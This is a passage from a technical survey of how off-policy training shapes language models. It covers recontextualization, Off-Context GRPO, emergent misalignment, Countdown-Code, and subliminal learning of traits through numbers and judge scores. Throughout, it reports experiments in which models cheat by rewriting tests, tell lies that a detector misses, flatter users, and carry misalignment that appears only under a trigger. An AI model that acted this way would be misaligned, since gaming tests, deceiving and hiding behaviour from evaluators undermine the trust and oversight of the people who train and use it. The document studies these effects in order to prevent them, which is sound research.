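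The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Training on the same answers with the system prompt left in place made cheating rarer, so the change of prompt caused the rise. The fine-tuned model cheated nearly as often as a model given ordinary training on nothing but cheats. However, the ordinary training kept the system prompt, which may have taught that model to cheat mainly when told to, so the comparison is less striking.

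The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before its code. According to a judge model, it mentioned the test cases in 50% of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one trace, the model considered adding a special condition to get around the wrong test, then wrote the correct function anyway. Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the training answers, including the reasoning. The model therefore learned to think about passing tests even when nobody had asked it to. After training, no filter removed the answers where this led to cheating.

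Importance weights could in principle have reduced this effect. Suppose only 10% of honest answers would have mentioned the tests under the plain prompt, instead of 50%. The answers that mention the tests would get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the others 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. This would restore the 10% share, but the effective sample size would fall from 146 to 89.

Several readers objected to the filtering. Some suggested that the judge might have missed some cheats. Azarbal replied that the dataset was small enough to check many answers by hand, which had turned up only two or three missed cheats, and that she had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Another concern was that filtering removes the problems where cheating comes naturally and leaves those where a model can only talk about it. She replied that each problem was sampled ten times, so even if the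 model cheats on a problem 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one answer is honest.

A third objection, raised in a comment on the post, is harder to answer. Although the training and test problems came from the same distribution, filtering is itself a shift, because training excludes every cheating answer and the test does not. Discarding some answers changes the behaviour policy, as with GLM-5's crash filter. However, filtering alone cannot explain the result, because the same filtered answers reduced cheating when the prompt stayed the same between sampling and training.

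Training on GPT-4o-mini's answers also made GPT-4o cheat more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheat less. In every model, removing the system prompt led to more cheating than keeping it, so the cause cannot be only a hidden trait that a model passes to copies of itself. Training on the code without the reasoning would test the explanation directly. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable but had not done it.

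### Reversing the contrast

Sampling answers under a better prompt than the one used for the update might prevent bad habits, since sampling under a worse one can teach them. Azarbal and colleagues developed a method called recontextualization based on this idea. They sample answers under a prompt that is neutral or discourages some misbehaviour, score them as usual, and then replace the prompt with a more permissive one for the update. The model is therefore trained as if it had behaved well despite having permission to misbehave, or had misbehaved only with permission.

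The first of their four experiments used tasks in which the user states a crude measure of success, such as the number of keywords. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each task, a judge picked the best by the crude measure, and the team fine-tuned the model on the winners. Using the same prompt for sampling and training increased gaming of the measure, whether that prompt was neutral, encouraging or discouraging. Recontextualization reduced gaming below its initial level. When the sampling prompt was neutral, this reduction required a training prompt that asked for gaming, and irrelevant prompts did not work.

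A general request to overfit to the measure worked better than naming the specific trick, which suggests that developers need not predict every exploit. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports less encouraging results for inoculation prompting, a related method that requests a bad behaviour during training and drops the request at deployment. It concludes that more complex traits need quite detailed prompts. In one case, the only prompt that eventually worked was based heavily on the prompt that had generated the data.

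The second experiment used short programming problems with three visible tests, the first of which was always wrong. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on the answers that passed the most tests made it cheat more. Recontextualization shifted the model towards correct solutions, most strongly when the sampling prompt forbade hard-coding the tests and the training prompt told it to do anything to pass them.

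The third experiment trained Llama 3.1 with GRPO for about 300 steps, using a reward model built with a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. The reward model learned to rank undetected lies above truthful answers and detected lies below them, so a policy could get more reward by telling lies that the detector missed. Recontextualized models lied less than models from standard training and got more true reward, which is 0 for every lie. A stronger KL penalty could also prevent lying, but it limited how much the model learned.

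The team later found that GRPO's clipping also contributed to this success. The importance ratio, which compared an answer's probability under the training prompt with its probability under the sampling prompt, often fell outside the clipping range, so many answers contributed nothing to the update. Standard training with artificially skewed ratios did about as well, as did using random training prompts. Much of the benefit in this experiment may therefore have come from smaller or fewer updates, although the prompt's wording still had some effect.

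When the detector caught 95% of lies, standard training reduced lying from 11.2% to 4.4% and reached a true reward of 1.90, while recontextualization reduced lying to 6.0% and reached 1.71. Recontextualization thus performs worse than standard training when the reward is already good, and developers often do not know how good their reward is.

In the fourth experiment, an 8-billion-parameter base model went through three rounds of sampling answers and fine-tuning on the best ones. The reward was the answer's quality plus 0.25 times its sycophancy, meaning how much it flattered or agreed with the user. Recontextualization matched standard training on quality and produced less sycophancy. The table shows how it affected scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval, which measures the general quality of its answers.

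| Sampling prompt → training prompt | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before these rounds | 60.1 | 23.3 |
| Neutral → neutral (standard) | 57.6 | 31.8 |
| Discourages sycophancy → neutral | 55.5 | 31.9 |
| Discourages sycophancy → encourages it | 55.4 | 30.0 |
| Neutral → encourages sycophancy | 55.5 | 29.3 |

Recontextualization reduced instruction-following by about two points more than standard training did. GPT-4.1-mini also lost some instruction-following in the first experiment, as did Llama with the weak lie detector, but not with the strong one. The method probably causes this loss. In the lie-detector experiment, only 25% of the answers were deceptive at the start of training, but the model was always trained under a prompt instructing it to lie. A model could learn from such data that it need not follow its prompt. Recontextualization also makes it harder to get the model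 to misbehave on request, which is usually welcome but can interfere with testing.

These experiments measure lying, cheating and flattery directly, so they are better evidence about safety than most work on off-policy corrections. But all of them used fairly short training. Anthropic reports that inoculation prompting sometimes becomes less effective when training runs for more epochs (passes through the data), and recontextualization may have the same problem.

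### The weight that aims at the plain prompt

Like LUFFY, the method of Agrawal and colleagues addresses problems that a model never solves. LUFFY adds another model's solution to the group, whereas Agrawal and colleagues put the opening of a reference solution in the prompt and let the model continue. The model won't have this hint at deployment, so their objective is the expected reward under the plain prompt x.

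Let π_old be the policy that wrote the answers and π the current one. The sampler's probability is then π_old(y | g(x)), and multiplying and dividing the policy gradient by it, as for any other sampler, gives

∇J = Σ π_old(y | g(x)) × [π(y | x)/π_old(y | g(x))] × r(y) ∇log π(y | x).

The factor in square brackets is the importance weight. The support condition is that the hinted prompt must give a nonzero probability to every rewarded answer that the current policy might write under the plain prompt. The weight is also a product of two ratios:

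[π(y | x)/π_old(y | x)] × [π_old(y | x)/π_old(y | g(x))].

The first measures policy lag, and the second measures only the effect of the prompt. Off-Context GRPO computes the combined weight for each token and uses it in GRPO's clipped objective.

*Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same weight for hints that list the model's own wrong answers, but it then applied LUFFY's shaping function to the weight. With LUFFY's γ of 0.1, a token that the hint made ten times likelier gets about three times the gradient of a token that the hint did not affect. Without shaping, the first token would get a tenth of the second token's gradient, so the shaping reverses the effect of the correction.

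### What the weight does to a hinted success

Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the success rate is p under the plain prompt and q with the hint, the average weight is p/q on successful answers and (1 − p)/(1 − q) on failures. If p is 0.1% and q is 50%, the average weight is 0.002 on successes and about 2 on failures. They interpret this as sensible credit assignment, since a success that depended on the hint gets little credit.

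They also argue that the failures still supply a gradient when p is close to 0. This claim is weaker than it sounds. Write S₊ and S₋ for the average gradient of the log-probability over successes and failures under the plain prompt. With q as the baseline, the expected update is

p(1 − q)S₊ − q(1 − p)S₋.

The average over all answers is zero, so (1 − p)S₋ = −pS₊, and the update simplifies to pS₊. This is the ordinary policy gradient, which is zero when p is 0, so an unbiased correction gives no training signal in that case, whatever the hint.

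The hint can still reduce the noise in the updates. With p at 0.1%, a group of 16 answers sampled without the hint rarely contains a success, while a group sampled with it almost always contains several. The expected update is the same, but the hint replaces rare, large updates with small, regular ones.

Token-level weights also leave useful bias. If a hint affects only three tokens in a 200-token solution, making each ten times more likely, the weight for the whole answer is 0.001. With token-level weights, the other 197 tokens each keep a weight of about 1, so training still largely reinforces the hinted solution.

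The main experiment used 595 problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 64 times each. Agrawal and colleagues chose each hint from five solution openings, taking the shortest that produced at least one success in eight attempts. Short hints keep the weights moderate, because the bound on each token weight's variance grows exponentially with the hint's length. The team compared their method with versions of POPE, BREAD and PrefixRL, which train under the hinted prompt or from a forced opening and rely on the skill carrying over to the plain prompt. The table shows single-attempt success rates in percent.

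| Training | 7B, three benchmarks | 3B, three benchmarks | 1.5B, three benchmarks | 3B, training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 27.8 | 23.5 | 17.6 | 1.0 |
| PrefixRL | 28.4 | 23.4 | 16.4 | 4.5 |
| BREAD | 29.5 | 22.7 | 17.5 | 4.7 |
| POPE | 30.3 | 24.0 | 17.9 | 6.1 |
| Off-Context GRPO | 31.7 | 25.2 | 19.4 | 1.3 |

Off-Context GRPO had the best benchmark average at every size, though the two smaller models had only one run per method. With the smaller models, some other hinted methods did worse than GRPO without hints. The last column supports the algebra above. On the hard training problems, the corrected 3-billion-parameter model barely improved, while uncorrected training with the hint raised success to as much as 6.1%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this difference nearly disappeared (6.2% with the correction, compared with 6.8% for POPE).

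Agrawal and colleagues also sampled answers with hints in the prompt, then trained the model on them under the plain prompt without correcting for the change. The gradients grew, and the reward collapsed.

### When the mismatch is the point

Recontextualization also samples answers under one prompt and trains on them under another without correction, but does so on purpose. Suppose a faulty reward is 1 point higher for a lie than for the truth, and the model lies 10% of the time under the sampling prompt and 50% under the training prompt. With the group average as the baseline, the uncorrected push towards lying is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Full importance weights restore the on-policy value, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is nearly three times as large.

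When developers fine-tune on selected answers, the correction can reverse the direction of training. If they keep the higher-scoring of two answers, 19% of the kept answers are lies, so training lowers the lying rate from 50%. A full correction would simulate sampling both answers under the training prompt. In that case, 75% of the kept answers would be lies, and training would raise the lying rate.

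A full importance weight generally gives recontextualization the same expected update as both sampling and training under the training prompt. The first recontextualization experiment included such matched prompts, and they all increased gaming. This is good but indirect evidence that the correction would remove the benefit, because nobody seems to have compared recontextualization with and without a full, unclipped weight. The lie-detector runs came closest, since they used a ratio between the two prompts, but the clipping makes them hard to interpret. Azarbal and colleagues now advise against importance sampling across the two prompts.

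Recontextualization might still give some protection after a correction. If the training prompt requests the misbehaviour, corrected recontextualization becomes inoculation prompting with fresh samples, which can work well. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models trained with a prompt that hinted at a loophole exploited it nearly 100% of the time with the hint and almost never without it. But it isn't guaranteed that cheating will stay tied to the training prompt, as inoculation requires, or that skill will carry over to other prompts, as POPE and similar methods require.

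Correcting with importance weights could even help in one respect, because the weights would favour the kinds of cheating that the permissive prompt makes likely. A model that cheats without permission may cheat differently from one that has permission, so training may fail to associate that kind of cheating with the permissive prompt. Azarbal finds this a plausible reason why inoculation with fresh samples might work better than recontextualization.

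The collapse that Agrawal and colleagues saw is a reason for caution about leaving out the correction, but adding a partial solution to the prompt changes a model's probabilities far more than adding an instruction to be honest. Developers can also correct only for the policy lag, and keep the deliberate effect of the prompts, by using the ratio π(y | x)/π_old(y | x) with the training prompt as x in both places.

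A training system may not do this by default. One that stores the sampler's probabilities and divides by them, as GLM-5's does, would include the effect of the prompt in its ratio. Its two-sided mask would then drop the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two prompts, which are probably the ones most important for recontextualization. To measure the conflict, developers could raise the part of the weight due to the prompt change to a power between 0 and 1, repeat the lie-detector experiment with several such powers, and count lies under a neutral prompt.

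## Habits carried over from another model's answers

When another model writes the training answers, as in LUFFY, the trained model can pick up habits that the developers never looked for. Some of these habits are visible in the answers, but others are passed on through data that show no sign of them.

### Bad advice from two authors

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that common remedies often leave a hidden form that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. They also tested whether it matters who wrote the data.

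The researchers collected bad answers to about 5,000 computer security questions from two models: GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model they were going to train, and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They used judge models to keep only answers that gave genuinely bad advice without a disclaimer. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on one model's answers. The training prompt was either the plain question or an educational request, which asked for poor advice to show at a security workshop.

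The test used eight unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck. The team asked each question both alone and inside a trigger, a few sentences saying the answer was for a security class. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Prompt in training | Author of the answers | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational request | Qwen3-32B | 0% | 11.6% |
| Educational request | GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |
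| Plain question | Qwen3-32B | 56.3% | 67.8% |
| Plain question | GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 65.9% |

After training on Qwen's answers to the educational request, GPT-4.1 looked safe in the ordinary test, but with the trigger, 29.8% of its answers to one question about what it would wish for were misaligned. When trained on its own answers instead, it gave no misaligned answers to any question.

This may be because the expected policy gradient is zero when a model imitates its own samples under the prompt that produced them. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers to the educational request therefore changed it little, apart from the effect of the filter. Training it on Qwen's answers moved it towards a different model, and part of the change was a tendency to give harmful answers in educational settings. So GPT-4.1 may have scored 0% partly because it hardly changed. In another experiment, which used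 false answers to trivia questions, Dubiński and colleagues discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a", so that training on a model's own answers would have some effect. Given the exact training prompt, GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own text and 21.6% after training on Qwen's.

GPT-4.1, however, would rarely answer the plain question with bad advice. In a parallel experiment, the team had GPT-4.1 write insecure code in response to the educational request, then trained it on that code under a plain prompt. They probably did the same with the bad advice. The answers were GPT-4.1's own but far off-policy for the training prompt.

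Bad advice in the data can't fully explain the misalignment, because both models' answers passed the same check and only Qwen's led to misalignment after training on the educational request. Training on another model's answers can't fully explain it either, because GPT-4.1's own answers did more harm than Qwen's in the ordinary test after training on the plain question. The results also don't prove that Qwen's answers contained a hidden signal, since the two sets of answers may differ visibly in wording or in how bad the advice is.

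Dubiński and colleagues do not explain why GPT-4.1's own answers did more harm in the plain setting. Possibly it had no new style to learn from them, so training mainly changed how readily it gave bad advice. The pattern was reversed with insecure code, where the model gave misaligned answers 28.7% of the time after training on its own code and 57.7% of the time after training on code by Anthropic's Claude.

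Training a model on its own answers also doesn't reliably protect it from misalignment. With false trivia answers and a longer prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on another model's text, but 2.1% after training on its own. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell only from 16.1% to 15.1%.

A text's likelihood under the model being trained seems to matter more than which model wrote it. The team collected false answers from five models and ranked the five answers to each question by how likely DeepSeek-V3.1 was to write them. After training on the likeliest answers, the model gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time under the training prompt. This rate rose to 8.7% with the fourth-ranked answers and was 7.4% with the least likely ones.

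Importance weights should therefore help in principle. Exact weights would make the distribution of Qwen's answers match that of GPT-4.1's own, and would give almost no weight to bad advice that the plain question rarely elicits. But weights for whole answers would be extremely uneven, and the team did not test them. The team also did not run reinforcement learning, so their experiments with a model's own answers only approximate fresh sampling.

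Filtering can also work, since the bad advice is visible, but it has to be thorough. After training on data that was 20% insecure code and otherwise harmless, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the ordinary test, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for answers in a code template.

### A few cheats in the warm-up data

*Countdown-Code* measured how a small amount of leftover bad data affects a model once reinforcement learning begins. The model gets one file with an arithmetic puzzle and another with a test that checks the solution, and it can edit both. It earns a reward when the test passes, so it can get the reward by solving the puzzle, changing it to an easier one, or rewriting the test to always pass. The researchers check the original arithmetic separately, so they know exactly how often a model cheats.

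The researchers first fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, using a common filter that kept every solution that passed the test. But o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer, and those cheats also passed, making up 1.2% of the data (about 190 solutions). The researchers then trained the models with GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles.

Without the warm-up, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. With it, models that had not learned to cheat before still started with a cheating rate near zero, but some cheated more and more as training went on. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B ended up cheating in more than 96% of their answers. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

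A rare cheat can come to dominate a model's answers. Suppose honest attempts succeed half the time, cheating always works, and the model cheats in 1% of its answers. The average reward is then 0.505, so a cheat has an advantage of +0.495, while honest attempts have an average advantage of −0.005.

The share of cheats in the warm-up data also mattered. In a separate test with 2,000 warm-up examples, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached a cheating rate of about 80% whether cheats made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data, but it reached that rate sooner when the share was higher. Two other small models cheated least when the share was 5%.

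The demonstrations may also have taught a particular way of cheating. Almost every time Qwen2.5-7B cheated, it rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone always changed the puzzle's target instead. Qwen2.5-7B's cheating carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the share of its passing solutions that exploited the visible tests rose from 3% to 38%.

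Removing the cheats before the warm-up prevented all this in Qwen2.5-7B, the only model the researchers tried it on. Cheating stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, and the model correctly solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tested. This is strong evidence that the 1.2% caused the problem in that model. The filter worked because a program could identify every cheat and because removing the cheats also removed the habit. In Azarbal's perfect-labels experiment, removing the cheats did not remove the habit.

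Fresh sampling could not have helped, because reinforcement learning already used the model's own new answers and made cheating more common in them. Importance weights in the warm-up would have nearly eliminated the influence of the cheats, because most of the original models almost never produced them, but would also have eliminated much of what the models could learn from o4-mini's answers. Once a model had the habit, the best remedy was to deduct part of the reward for each detected cheat, which kept cheating below 20% while honest performance continued to improve.

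### Safety training as a buffer

Most models without the warm-up did not learn to cheat, plausibly because they almost never tried to. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) describes a similar protection against harmful advice, which it calls a safety buffer. On-policy training can reinforce only what the model already samples, so safety training that makes harmful answers rare also keeps them from being rewarded.

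Researchers trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO and simulated users. Half of the users gave high ratings to pleasant but harmful advice, such as encouragement to start smoking. The other half rated more sensibly, and the models could use cues in the prompt to tell the two groups apart. The researchers measured how much more harmful the models' answers to the first group became.

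Each run produced only about 3,000 answers, so an answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would have had about a 3% chance of appearing at least once. That rarity would give no protection if the training data included a single outside example of the answer.

When models played a therapist, larger models became less harmful than smaller ones, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. The protection came from safety training rather than size. Two 7-billion-parameter models without chat or safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harm.

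In two other settings the effect of size reversed. The correlation was +0.81 when a general chatbot gave personal advice and +0.72 when it discussed politics. In both, the model had to infer from a user's writing style what the user wanted to hear, and larger models were probably better at this. When the researchers gave the advice chatbot a therapist's role, stated users' vulnerability explicitly and removed the differences in writing style, the correlation came close to the one in the therapy setting.

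The buffer is also hard to measure in advance. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all showed no measurable harm before the therapy training, so a developer who sampled their answers then would have seen no difference between them. Yet the smallest ended up more harmful than models with even fewer parameters.

Eshuijs and colleagues argue that off-policy training lacks the buffer that on-policy training provides, but this is an inference because they trained only with GRPO. It fits *Countdown-Code*, where a few outside examples were enough to start a habit that then spread when the model trained on its own fresh samples. In principle, importance weights would restore some of the buffer by giving almost no weight to answers the model would not produce. LUFFY's shaping function does the opposite by favouring unlikely tokens.

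### A preference hidden in numbers

In all these experiments, a careful reader could find the bad advice or the cheat. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that show no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. The replication by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, follows their design:

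1. A system prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves owls, for example.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A second copy of the original model, the student, is fine-tuned on 10,000 of these sequences without the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal and compare it with a control student, trained on numbers from a model without the prompt.

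In many cases, the student names the teacher's favourite animal more often than the control does. The effect can be very large. In the replication, a control student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, while a student trained on numbers from a teacher with that preference named him in about 78%.

A short calculation suggests that imitating the teacher on any text, including numbers, tends to move the student towards the teacher's trait if both start from the same weights, as they normally do. Suppose the student has parameters θ and the teacher has θ + δ, where the small change δ produces the trait. Their outputs on any text differ by about Jδ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning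 rate. The dot product of this step with δ is η|Jδ|², which is never negative. If the models start from different weights, their derivatives differ and there is no reason to expect the step to align with δ. The calculation is only a rough guide when the trait comes from a system prompt, because the prompt doesn't change the teacher's parameters.

The 2026 replications confirm the effect but show that it varies in strength. Van der Weijden and colleagues found it strongly in Qwen2.5-7B, more weakly in Gemma 3, and hardly at all in Ministral. It was also weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. For some preferences the effect reversed. For example, a student trained on numbers from a dog-loving teacher named dogs less often than the control did.

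A student may also acquire a related trait rather than the teacher's own. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's output changed the probabilities of 30 possible answers, using five models and several kinds of data. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one. For instance, training on the output of a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering green more than emerald. A test for only the teacher's trait can therefore miss much of what the student learned.

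Filtering by content cannot reliably remove the effect. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's sequences from control data, and it did barely better than chance (0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Filtering by probability looks more promising. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues had eliminated the effect by masking the tokens on which the teacher's and student's predictions differed.

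Full importance weights would also remove the trait on average. They reweight the teacher's sequences to match the student's distribution, under which the expected imitation gradient is zero, but this removes everything else the student could learn by imitation too. Fresh samples from the student have the same effect, because they don't reflect the teacher's preference.

### Is low-rank fine-tuning to blame?

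Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves memory and compute. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. The shorter dimension of the thin matrices, called the rank, limits how complex the addition can be. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, an addition of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

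In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was strongest at an intermediate rank and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It peaked at rank 8 for a preference for cats and rank 64 for eagles. The proposed explanation is that a low-rank adapter cannot reproduce the teacher's numbers precisely, so it learns a shortcut that ties the numbers to the preference.

The effect also depended on the prompt. A student model trained under Qwen's default system prompt, on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same prompt but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Switching off the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect for cats and eagles. A hidden preference can therefore depend on a trigger, as the misalignment in GPT-4.1 did, and a test under a different prompt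 could miss it.

This is good evidence that the effect is fragile in the open models they tested, but weaker evidence about subliminal learning in general. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method. Van der Weijden and colleagues and Zhao and Zhong all used LoRA at rank 8, so their results don't test the argument. If the argument holds more widely, training all the weights would be a simpler remedy than filtering or reweighting.

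### A trait in a judge's scores

Fresh sampling prevents a student from picking up traits through another model's text, but the student can still pick them up through the reward. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) demonstrated this with GRPO. The student trained only on its own current outputs, and the other model contributed only one number per output.

The students were small Llama and Qwen models that wrote lists of invented words or numbers. To make each judge, Kim and Choi prompted or fine-tuned a copy of the student's starting model to prefer one animal. The reward was the log-probability that the judge gave to the student's list. They trained each student twice from the same starting point, with judges that preferred different animals, and compared the two resulting models' preferences after 80 steps.

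A judge's animal slightly changes which lists it finds likely. Judges that scored invented words favoured letters from their animal's name, and judges that scored numbers had small biases towards larger or smaller ones. GRPO reinforces the favoured lists. To first order, one step changes the student's preference B by

ΔB ≈ η Σ A(c) k(c),

where the sum runs over the student's lists, A(c) is the advantage of list c, and k(c) is the overlap between the gradient of B and the gradient of log π(c). If k(c) is positive, making the list more likely also strengthens the preference. The trait therefore transfers when the judge's small biases favour lists with a positive k.

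Of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, 46 were usable, and 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate. The effects in these 17 were small: the relative probability of the two animals' names differed between the paired students by about 2% to 18%. The animals that the students named changed in only two combinations, which could be due to chance.

An intervention provides the best evidence that the judge's preference caused the change. In two combinations, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and trained on the average score, which removed only the difference between the judges. The transfer disappeared, although the student's policy changed about as much as before.

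They then used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The student's description of its own manner shifted detectably at some point in seven of twelve combinations, but by the end of training two of these shifts ran against the judge's preference. When the students chose between two descriptions of themselves, the shift was at most about one percentage point. These changes are real but slight, and because training was short, they don't show how far a trait would spread with longer training. The reward is also unusual because it is based on how likely the judge would be to write the answer, while most AI judges rate an answer's quality.

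The usual off-policy corrections don't apply here, because the importance weights are all 1 and there is no drift. The trait enters through the covariance between advantages and the gradients of the log-probability, which is the part of the update that corrections are meant to preserve. The rules already filtered out the animals' names, but the trait still transferred. It also transferred when Kim and Choi replaced the judge's scores with their ranks, in both combinations where they tried this, even though their runs already included a KL penalty.

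Switching to judges built on the other model family did help, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 combinations. The judges' animal still affected which lists they favoured, but they did not favour the lists that would have shifted the student's preference. Using a different model family may also reduce performance, since Malik and colleagues found that such mismatches can make reinforcement learning work much worse.
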